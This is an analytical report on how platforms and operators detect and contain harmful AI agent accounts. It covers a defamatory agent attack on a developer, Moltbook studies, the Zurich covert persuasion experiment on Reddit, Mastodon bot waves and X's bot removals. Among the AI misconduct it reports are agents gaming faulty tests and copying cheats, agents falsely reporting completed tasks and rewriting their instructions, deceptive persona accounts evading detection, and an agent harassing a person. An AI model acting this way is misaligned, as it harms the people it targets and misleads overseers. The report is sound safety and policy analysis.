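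Shambaugh's reply may still have increased the number of people who believed the agent. Suppose the article would have convinced every reader if nobody had answered it, and that only a quarter of readers sided with the agent after he replied. The reply would then have reduced the number convinced only if it less than quadrupled the readership, and the publicity almost certainly more than quadrupled it.

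But the total is a poor guide to whether Shambaugh was right to respond. Most of the extra readers were strangers, whereas a future employer searching for his name might have found the attack anyway and would now find his answer too. He also wanted to warn people about such agents, which required publicity.

In its story about the incident on Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. He suspects that a chatbot couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI tools, and made them up. Deleting the agent's article would not have affected these quotations, which came from a different AI tool and were published by a trusted site.

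Ars Technica, however, had editors whom readers could reach. A staff message quoted under Shambaugh's second post indicates that the editors pulled the story the same afternoon. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". Shambaugh sees this as accountability working as it should, but there was no comparable process for the agent.

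### Six days without anyone to stop it

Shambaugh learned of the attack quickly, because the agent tagged him when it posted the link. He could reject its code but had no way to turn it off or take down its blog. He publicly asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The Register wrote to the Gmail address attached to the agent's GitHub account and got no answer.

The operator probably knew about the negative reactions well before coming forward. By the operator's own account, the agent reported the negative reactions to its link, and the operator replied only "you should act more professional". In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quoted before the operator's statement appeared, the agent also mentioned receiving guidance. The agent kept running because the one person with direct control over it chose not to stop it. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested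 in the "social experiment" to shut it down. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the six-day delay remains unexplained.

GitHub could have acted without the operator, since it hosted both the account and the blog. The published accounts contain no sign that anyone asked it to suspend the agent. Shambaugh wanted the activity to stop but asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. If someone had asked for a suspension, GitHub would still have had to decide whether the article broke its rules. Shambaugh repeatedly called the article defamatory in his posts, but he said in an interview for an actuaries' magazine that he did not consider it libelous (Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, 2026).

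The companies whose models powered the agent were less able to contain it. The operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company would see everything the agent did. If one had cut it off, the agent could presumably have continued with another company's model.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be labeled, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. A label alone would not have helped him, because Rathbun's website already identified the agent as an AI and readers still did not know whom to contact about the article.

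GitHub's terms go slightly further and allow automated accounts if the holder gives a valid email address and accepts responsibility for what the account does. But The Register found that GitHub does not specify whether the holder must provide a working public address or respond to complaints. A stricter platform could pass urgent complaints to the operator privately and pause the account if nobody answers within a few hours. In this case, however, the operator might have replied only that the agent would behave more professionally.

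An operator can be reached without being publicly named. When Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, he told claimants to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would prove control of the agent without revealing the claimant's name. That would be enough to ask the operator to shut the agent down, but not to sue.

Finding the operator through the courts would have been much slower. Shambaugh told Weiss that it would take a subpoena to GitHub for the email address and then another to Google, which might not lead to a person. He added that a court case lasting a couple of years is too slow for incidents that happen this fast. Legal tracing could still deter careless operators, because they would know that someone might eventually find them.

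Tracing an agent also doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the harm. Shambaugh thinks AI companies, the makers of tools such as OpenClaw and the people who run agents all need safeguards, but is unsure how to divide responsibility among them. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a similar overlap when an agent makes a mistaken purchase. The company deploying it could have required approval, and the user could have chosen not to let it buy things. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail, calls for protocols on who is responsible when autonomous systems cause harm.

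Publicly naming an operator also carries risks. Some Hacker News commenters thought the operator should tell Shambaugh who they were, while others expected that naming the operator would lead to death threats. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. A registry that only the platform could read would reduce this danger, but an operator planning harassment could register with false details or publish from their own website.

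## Moltbook, a network where agents post to one another

Rathbun's attack reached most of its readers because people passed it on. On Moltbook, an agent's audience is mainly other agents, so the site can help show whether harmful content spreads between agents without people spreading it.

Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026 and works much like the forum site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents by 6 October. By then, the number of agents active in a week had fallen more than tenfold from its peak of about 124,000, though the site still received about 10,000 posts a day. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, mention Meta as an investor that took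 an interest in the site.

### How agents join and post

An agent registers with a single request to Moltbook's server, and a person then confirms ownership by email and a post on X. The site caters to agents, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that it does not restrict human participation.

Agents built on OpenClaw download a checklist from Moltbook's server at every check-in and work through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instructions and found that the interval between check-ins went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. They also measured what happened after each new rule:

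| Date in 2026 | Rule | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day activity down 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts down 83% |
| About 1 March | No posting "just because it's been a while" | Daily posts down 48% |

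A written limit does little if the server doesn't enforce it. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts posted about 131,000 comments, almost all on 5 February, despite a stated limit of 100 a day.

The other drops are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The week before the limits on new agents included a record burst of commenting, which may exaggerate the 88% drop. Cryptocurrency posts fell partly because all posting fell. Their share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it later climbed above 50%. Still, the drop in March suggests that Moltbook can edit one file to slow many agents that it does not run.

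### The security breach and the shutdown

At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. According to Li, the database exposed about 1.5 million keys, each of which let its holder post as an agent. The data also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that nearly every X account linked to an agent owned only one. Both findings may be right, because most registered agents never posted and one person can hold many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. It is therefore unclear how many people would have to act to stop the agents.

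Moltbook went offline and reset the keys, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours and ended on the afternoon of 3 February. Li gives its start as 31 January in some places and 1 February in another, but only 1 February is consistent with a 44-hour outage.

Other data cast doubt on whether the whole site was down. The archive used in *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) contains a continuous run of comments from early on 2 February until late on 4 February. Some comments in Li's own data also date from 2 February.

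### Inferring human steering from posting times

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Li argues that people were responsible for most of these posts.

Because agents check in on a schedule, one left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the mean interval. A result of zero means perfectly even spacing. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

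The upper threshold is reasonable for an agent on a fixed schedule. If the agent posts at each check-in with probability p, independently of earlier check-ins, the ratio is √(1 − p), which never exceeds 1. But the ratio is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its check-ins. Many agents that choose when to post would therefore fall outside the autonomous group.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle group, but Li attributes the theme to people because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart. Talk of "my human" came from Moltbook's suggestions for posts, and the evidence on secret languages was mixed.

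None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. Four agents drawn at random from all those classified would have a 51% chance of including none from the autonomous group.

Irregular timing can also occur without a person posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents were irregular, although most of their actions came minutes or seconds apart, far too fast for a person typing. Their measure included comments, while Li's used only posts, so the results are not directly comparable, but a script that posts in bursts would look irregular by either measure.

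### The restart as a natural experiment

Li checks the method mainly against the restart. Among agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-steered agents returned first because their owners were paying attention, while the owners of autonomous agents took longer to notice that their agents needed reconnecting.

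The outage could have produced this result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it. Its 18 ordinary intervals and one long one give a ratio of about 1.5, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals under one second but does not mention removing the gap left by the outage. Agents that were active before the outage and returned quickly would therefore tend to look irregular, whether or not a human influenced them.

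Li also measured timing within short windows, which avoids this problem for the days after the restart. From 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of agents were in the autonomous group, up from 9.2% before. Li interprets this as autonomous agents resuming first, which contradicts the other account. Even if human-steered agents did return first, that would show which agents had attentive owners, not who decided what the agents posted.

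Li's conclusion about the famous posts may still be right. Better evidence for it comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Li reports that Stewart traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

### Half-lives measured in replies

Li also reports a half-life of 0.58 conversation levels for threads started by human-steered agents and 0.72 for those started by autonomous ones. The original post is level 0, a comment on it is level 1, and a reply to that comment is level 2. These half-lives measure thread depth, so they cannot go into the exposure formula, which needs a half-life in hours.

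The average word count in human-seeded threads fell from 119 at level 0 to 65 at level 1 and 16 at level 2. Li reads the shorter half-life as a sign that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, but a short reply can repeat a harmful claim just as well as a long one.

The half-life of 0.72 for autonomous threads is also doubtful. It implies that more than half of the decline in length should have happened by level 1, but the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words, so length had not fallen at all by then. Only 267 threads were deep enough for the analysis.

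Eziz found that fewer than 10% of comments got a reply, but half of the replies came within five seconds. Some posts stayed active for days, however. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a post was roughly inversely proportional to its age, much as on Twitter.

### How much of the content was harmful

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites an early estimate that 27% of 44,000 posts were harmful. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimated 27.6% for about 2.5 million posts and comments. Their figure offers only limited support for the earlier one, because they used the same categories and extended the labels of some 44,000 posts to the rest by comparing the texts' meaning.

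Their definition of harm covers three categories:

| Category | What it includes | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, love-bombing, anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% |
| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

Most of the posts counted as harmful contain manipulative rhetoric, and many of these are about the agents' own identity. Without that category, the harmful share is about 10%. Even this lower figure is not comparable with the 0.09% measured for Grok's replies, which covers only abusive language and not scams.

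Ten of about 30,500 accounts produced 20.5% of the harmful items. Stopping those ten at the start would have prevented these items, but nobody could have been sure then which accounts they would be. Other agents gave the ten accounts 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received nearly 97% of upvotes.

### Whether negativity spreads through replies

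The largest test of contagion on Moltbook concerns tone. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a language model to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts averaged 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. But only 30% of replies to negative content were negative, while 53% were neutral and 17% were positive.

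Some negativity carries over from content to its replies. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, only about 20% of replies to negative content were negative. Negative posts also get more comments. With both effects combined, a negative post drew about 0.46 negative comments on average, roughly six times as many as a neutral post. This estimate assumes that the reply percentages, which also cover replies to comments, hold for posts alone.

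A chain reaction dies out if each item sets off fewer than one other on average, and 0.46 is well below that. Replies also become rarer further down a thread. In Eziz's data, posts with at least one comment averaged 5.57 direct replies, comments on a post 0.15, and replies to those comments 0.008.

Tone is only a rough measure of harm. A cheerful advertisement for a scam counts as positive, and a complaint about a software bug may count as negative. The link between posts and their comments is stronger for toxicity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 30% of toxic comments were on toxic posts, though they emphasize the 70% that were not. That 30% is about ten times the share of toxic items on the site as a whole. But this clustering does not show that one agent's abuse caused another's, because political topics attract insults in both posts and comments.

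Reply chains also miss agents that read a post and write something similar elsewhere. Ben chaabane and colleagues found no sign that one day's posts predicted the next day's comments better than they predicted comments on the same day. That makes a slow spread of negativity across the site less likely, but a daily average could hide a harmful idea spreading within a small group.

### When agents copy one another

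Experiments can test copying more directly because the researcher controls what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty. Vaid told them not to write code that passed the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so contagion did not cause this part of the effect.

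In later rounds, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Vaid found that agents copied cheats they saw accepted, so cheating also spread from one agent to another.

The task probably explains much of the contrast with Moltbook. Vaid's agents had a problem to solve, and a teammate's cheat gave them a working solution when they needed one. Moltbook's checklist gives agents no such goal, and an insult in someone else's post does not help them achieve anything. The studies also measure different things. An agent can answer a harmful post in a neutral tone and still follow its advice.

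*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines a June 2026 case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. The agents copied page choices, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how common each was in what they could see. When the page in front of an agent and the site's recent edits favored different wording, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. These habits were harmless in themselves, but they suggest that whoever writes first on a page strongly influences the agents that arrive later.

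### Networks with human readers

Moltbook's figures are of little use for estimating how many people would see a harmful post elsewhere. They count votes and comments from agents, not views by people, and people saw many of the famous posts as screenshots on other networks. On a site that promotes posts with many comments, even a neutral reply may increase a post's exposure, since the ranking may not distinguish calm replies from angry ones.

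Copying between agents probably matters more on networks such as X, where an agent reads a thread before replying. According to xAI, Grok picked up hostility from people's posts in July 2025, and its replies then became part of what it read. Agents in the same thread could influence one another in this way, especially if they shared a goal such as attracting followers or selling a product.

Removing posts would then do more than reduce human exposure, because a post can influence other agents after its author is no longer active. On the wiki, the typical agent was active for about two hours, but its pages stayed up for a median of about 15 days before the moderator deleted them.

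## Finding agent accounts among human ones

Moltbook users expect accounts to be agents, but on most networks an agent can pass for a human user. The platform therefore has to identify the account as an agent as well as work out what is wrong with its posts. Until it does, moderators may delete individual posts that people report, but they have no particular reason to stop the account or look for others with the same operator.

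### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The researchers wanted to know how often language models could earn deltas from people who didn't know an AI was taking part.

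Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. Software picked suitable new posts and assigned each one at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. In the third condition, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 candidate replies, ran a knockout tournament with a language model as the judge, and published the winner.

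A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content, so these were not strictly agent accounts. This hardly affects detection, because Reddit and its users could not see whether a person had approved a comment.

The personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-style ones 9%, compared with 3% for comments by people. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates. The team also analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, excluding those that were later deleted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, object that the team did not control for other bots in the discussions. Still, the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so their comments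 clearly appealed to some readers.

### The accounts Reddit missed

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers launched 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had a shadow ban, which hides an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 kept posting. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 comments in total over roughly four months, or about 15 a day. The researchers' figure of 10 to 15 comments a day must therefore cover all 13 accounts together. Each account commented about once a day, so a limit on posting speed would not have caught them.

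The case is useful because the operators revealed how many accounts they had, which platforms rarely learn. Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) in two weeks and apparently none in the 15 weeks after that. If the remaining accounts had faced the same odds in every two-week period, the chance of even one of the 34 lasting to the end would have been less than 1%. Either Reddit mainly checked new accounts, or something about the remaining 13 made them harder to detect. Alpert and Adams note that nobody has explained why those 13 were left, and it is also unclear how Reddit identified the other 21.

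The missed accounts did most of the posting. Thirty-four accounts running for 17 weeks would total 578 account-weeks. Catching 21 of them after two weeks reduces this to 263, and the 13 missed accounts make up 84% of that. Catching the 21 on the first day would have removed at most another 42 account-weeks, while catching the 13 after four weeks would have removed 169.

Users did not help the moderators find the accounts either. The draft reports that nobody in the community ever raised concerns that an AI had written the comments. Some people may have had doubts and kept them to themselves.

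The 13 accounts came to light because the researchers told the moderators about them, as planned. According to a journalist's account in the AI Incident Database, more than a month of argument followed before the moderators informed the community on Saturday 26 April 2025. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit had banned all the accounts by Monday evening. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, which is consistent with it having found 21 of the 34.

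If the deception counts as harm, it took five to six months to contain. The accounts stopped posting when the researchers had finished their experiment. The last accounts were removed more than a month after the researchers first told the moderators about it, which an operator with worse intentions would not have done.

### The dispute over consent

The subreddit does not allow undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. They also objected to the invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a victim of statutory rape and another that wrote against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". The model's instructions for guessing users' personal details also included the false statement that those users had given informed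 consent.

The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the topic's importance justified it, and that people behave realistically only if they don't know they are being tested. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had measured persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same subreddit, without experimenting on anyone.

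Researchers can use a downloaded copy of a site to test whether an argument is convincing, but they need test accounts on the live site to find out whether the platform detects that an AI agent is making it. Reddit could run such a test with the moderators' agreement and without having the accounts pose as rape victims.

The University of Zurich changed its position within days. In a reply that the moderators published, it said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so blocking publication would be disproportionate. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning. After Reddit announced legal demands, the university said that it was investigating and that the researchers had decided not to publish. Its ethics committee had earlier called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee's non-binding advice was to inform participants as far as possible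 and obey the platform's rules. It now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to consult online communities first.

The researchers have also stopped using the data. That may be the right outcome for the people they deceived, but the main evidence on persuasion is now a short draft that outsiders cannot check.

### Sign-up waves on Mastodon

Mastodon is a network of independently run servers that exchange posts, and volunteers moderate many of the servers. Szell (2026), who helps run the server datasci.social, reported on 30 August that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% in recent weeks and blamed AI bots. The server added a rule that only humans may join, though Szell did not expect the bots to follow it.

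A week later, an administrator of the Welsh server Toot Wales described an agent that appealed against its suspension and also emailed the help line (jaz, 2026). In its appeal, the agent argued that it had done nothing the server's policy prohibits. Appeals are meant to correct mistakes about people. If agents can file them with almost no effort, moderators have to either spend more time reading them or reject appeals more quickly, which hurts anyone suspended by mistake.

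On 11 September, IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, began collecting advice on a wave of bulk sign-ups that administrators knew as "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026) reports that the method of attack changed several times within days and that "each mitigation is quickly overcome". One administrator's filter had blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours.

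IFTAS asked administrators to share details only in private, in case the attacker was reading their discussions. This is sensible, but it leaves out small servers whose administrators have no private contact with others. Moderators could work more openly during an earlier spam attack. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) reports that the moderators had a shared list of affected servers within an hour of seeing the first messages.

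It is unclear whether AI agents were behind the Boom Protocol accounts. A person editing a simple script could also have changed tactics every few days. The number of sign-ups is weak evidence of agents, because scripts could produce far larger waves before agents were common. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that registrations on Mastodon's largest server jumped from about three a minute to 900. The agent that appealed its suspension is better evidence of something new, although it is only one case.

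On Mastodon, each server has to suspend fake accounts itself, even after someone else has identified them. By May 2026, IFTAS (2026) had found more than 2,500 accounts from a Russian propaganda network on 180 servers. It had reported every account, and servers had suspended about 60%, leaving roughly 1,000. These were not necessarily AI agent accounts, but an operator who spread agents across Mastodon in the same way would benefit from the same delay.

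### Approval before the first post

Many Mastodon servers require a moderator to approve each new account, partly to prevent the mass creation of spam accounts, as Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023) explains. A rejected account never posts, so S in the exposure formula is zero and exposure is too, no matter how fast the account would have posted or how many views it would have had.

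The protection depends on the moderator's judgment and covers only accounts on that server. Posts still arrive from servers that let anyone join. TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks* reports that Mastodon reduced this problem during an earlier series of attacks by no longer leaving new servers fully open by default. Administrators can still open them.

When a server requires approval to join, newcomers have to wait, and some never get in. Suppose ten people a day apply to a server, and then 100 bots a day start applying too. At two minutes per application, the moderator's work goes from 20 minutes a day to three hours and 40 minutes. If the moderator recognizes 95% of the bots and mistakes 5% of the people for bots, about one person is turned away every two days, and five bots a day still get in, making up about a third of new members.

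Written applications may also be getting less useful for screening new accounts. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, who suspected that a marketing campaign was using a language model to assess a Mastodon server and write a plausible request to join. Kingsbury lacked the time and emotional energy to keep screening for such attacks, knowing that each mistake could cut a real person off from a small community.

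A gentler version would let newcomers read and follow others immediately, and hold only their first few posts for review. Moderators would then judge an account by its posts rather than its promises. This should work well against crude spam, but it would probably not have stopped the Zurich accounts, whose comments looked acceptable for months.

### iLands and the unwanted emails

In the same weeks, another group of AI agents was sending spam emails offering to do paid work. They came from iLands, a platform on which people set up agents to look for such work. Nothing published so far connects iLands to the Boom Protocol accounts. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the offers, such as checking an article's facts for $20 or describing what surveillance cameras had recorded. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the journalist Ernie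 Smith reports more than a dozen of these emails in three days and explains that the agents need money to pay for their own computing.

Many of these agents introduced themselves as AI, so recipients needed a way to stop the emails rather than a detector. Jeff Sebo, who studies the ethics of AI at New York University, received about 40 in a week. Limiting how many emails each agent could send would have done little for him if 40 different agents had each written once. The limit has to cover the total number of emails a recipient gets from all the agents on the platform.

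iLands is in a position to impose one, because the agents run on its infrastructure. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, apologized to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform or from people behind the emails. By 15 September, the company had added a link with which recipients could unsubscribe from all iLands emails. Tang said that rate limits, controls to stop further contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably prevent several agents from approaching the same person, were still under review. The unsubscribe link puts the work on the recipient and can't prevent the first email.

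### What X's removals achieved

In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, justified the removal by saying that using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Bier posted updates on the campaign for 24 hours. They showed that some spammers were using Grok to post their replies automatically, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

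*Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam in 2024. That averages about 1,500 a minute, so X suspended as many accounts every 28 minutes as in the whole July sweep. *X may continue its ban wave* (Roboin, 2026) reports that Bier gave a rate of 208 bots a minute during another wave of bans in April 2026. The figures probably count different things, since X may stop many spam accounts before they post anything. None of the figures measures how many people saw the accounts' posts.

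In August, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement.

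Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centers. A lack of likes and replies doesn't quite prove that, and the rest of the 200 accounts may have reached more people. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by early September, so it publicized the accounts' message far more than their own posts had.

This looks like one of the better containment results on record, though. X seems to have stopped these accounts within a few posts, while Reddit missed 13 of the Zurich accounts for months. Two hundred thousand accounts from one source probably leave more traces in common than 13 that each comment once a day, which may explain the difference. In October, X reported suspending another 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged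 foreign influence operations*).

### The cost of false alarms

There seem to be no published error rates for X's sweeps. Reddit detected 62% of the Zurich accounts, but that figure covers a single operator and comes without a count of the people Reddit flagged by mistake in the same period.

When agents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose a network has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are agents. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people will flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. For nine out of ten flagged accounts to be agents, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one person in a thousand.

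The same detector does much better on the sign-up queue in the earlier example, which receives 100 bots and ten people a day. It would flag 90 bots a day and one person every ten days. Automatic screening is therefore much safer during a sign-up wave than in a sweep of established accounts, where most of those flagged would be people who could lose their followers and years of posts.

In March 2026, Bier confirmed that a bug in X's new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Users had been complaining for days about suspensions for "inauthentic behaviors" and about appeals that X rejected instantly. One said that an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months. Some of these suspensions may have been justified, but people suspended by mistake depend on someone reading their appeals.

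When a platform mistakes a human account for an agent, how long the restriction lasts matters as much as how often this happens. A platform can act on weaker evidence if it pauses a suspicious account for a few hours while someone checks it, rather than banning it permanently. If the account does belong to an agent, the pause would also stop it during the period when its new posts do the most harm.

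### Rules for declaring automated accounts

Platforms could avoid much of this guesswork if operators declared their agents. X has had a label for automated accounts since 2022, and Mastodon and Bluesky also let operators mark an account as a bot. Mastodon servers and Reddit communities can add their own rules. The Mastodon server datasci.social, for example, excluded bots altogether. The Zurich team broke a rule of r/changemyview, and a moderator told Retraction Watch that the team's accounts had also violated Reddit's general ban on misleading impersonation.

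An operator who wants to deceive people will leave the label off, so these rules do little to shorten the detection delay. But they can shorten the time from detection to suspension, because once moderators are confident that an account is an undeclared agent, they can suspend it for that reason alone, without deciding whether each post is false, abusive or merely annoying. A comment like the one from the invented rape survivor on Reddit, for example, breaks few other rules if the story is true.

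An agent's declaration that it is an AI doesn't indicate how it will behave, as the iLands emails and the attack on Scott Shambaugh showed. X's position is also less consistent than Bier's statement suggests, because Grok has no human in the loop either. X probably distinguishes Grok from other agents because it replies openly and mostly when someone tags it. X would have to exempt Grok from a general rule against AI accounts, even though Grok's failures have done the most documented harm of any AI account on X.

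## Brakes an operator can build into an agent account

An operator knows which account its agent uses, so it can build in brakes before the first post, whereas a platform usually has to find the account before slowing it down. Some of the operator's brakes can work while everyone is asleep.

| Brake | Effect | Main cost | Known use on agent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier check before posting | Harmful posts it recognizes never appear | Blocks some harmless posts | Grok, from July 2025 |
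| Short holding queue | Detection can start before posts appear | Every post is late | Only queues that wait for a person |
| Hourly cap | Fewer harmful posts per hour of delay | Turns users away at busy times | Common |
| Updates to a few replies first | Fewer posts from a faulty version | Fixes arrive late too | None found |
| Automatic halt | Earlier halt | Outages from false alarms | Proposal only |
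| Reduced mode | Partial halt | Lost features | Grok, July 2025 |
| Bulk deletion | Earlier removal | Harmless posts may go too | Possible within platform limits |

### Checking posts before anyone sees them

An operator can use a classifier, a program that reads each draft post and blocks it if it looks harmful. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and nobody deletes the rest, a 16-hour incident causes as much exposure as one of about three hours without the check. The classifier will also block some harmless posts by mistake. At Grok's rate of about 13,000 replies an hour, wrongly blocking 1% would leave 130 people an hour without an answer, which is annoying but much less serious than suspending a person's account by mistake.

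xAI announced a check of this kind during the July 2025 incident. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), Grok's account wrote that the company had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". There seem to be no published error rates for it. Six months later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a nonprofit's review based on tests of Grok's app, website and X account, still described "failing content moderation". Lawfare quotes its finding that moderation was weakest where content could spread most. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists classifier filters only for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the company may run others.

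Classifiers can flag harmless posts and miss harmful ones. Migliarini and colleagues cite flagged replies in which Grok swore but was fairly harmless. In one, a user had asked it to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal into the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In another, Grok swore while explaining why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water. Their classifier, Detoxify, flagged no attacks on ethnic or religious groups, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped the translation but perhaps let through much of the antisemitism of July 2025.

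Some newer methods check a text while the model is still writing it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how soon detectors flagged made-up content after it began. The best detectors needed 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same rate of false alarms. These figures leave out errors the detectors missed. For a draft post, missed errors matter far more than the delay, because nobody can read the draft yet.

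A person can also check each post before it is published. Implexa's *Twitter autopilot*, a set of instructions for agents that post on X, includes a draft mode in which the agent saves each post to a file and notifies a human. This mode is easy to undo because the setting is a text file that the agent is supposed to read before posting. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own operating instructions, and several reported completing tasks they had not completed. A separate program that holds the keys to the account is a safer brake, because the agent can then submit drafts but can't publish them.

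### Posting caps and gradual updates

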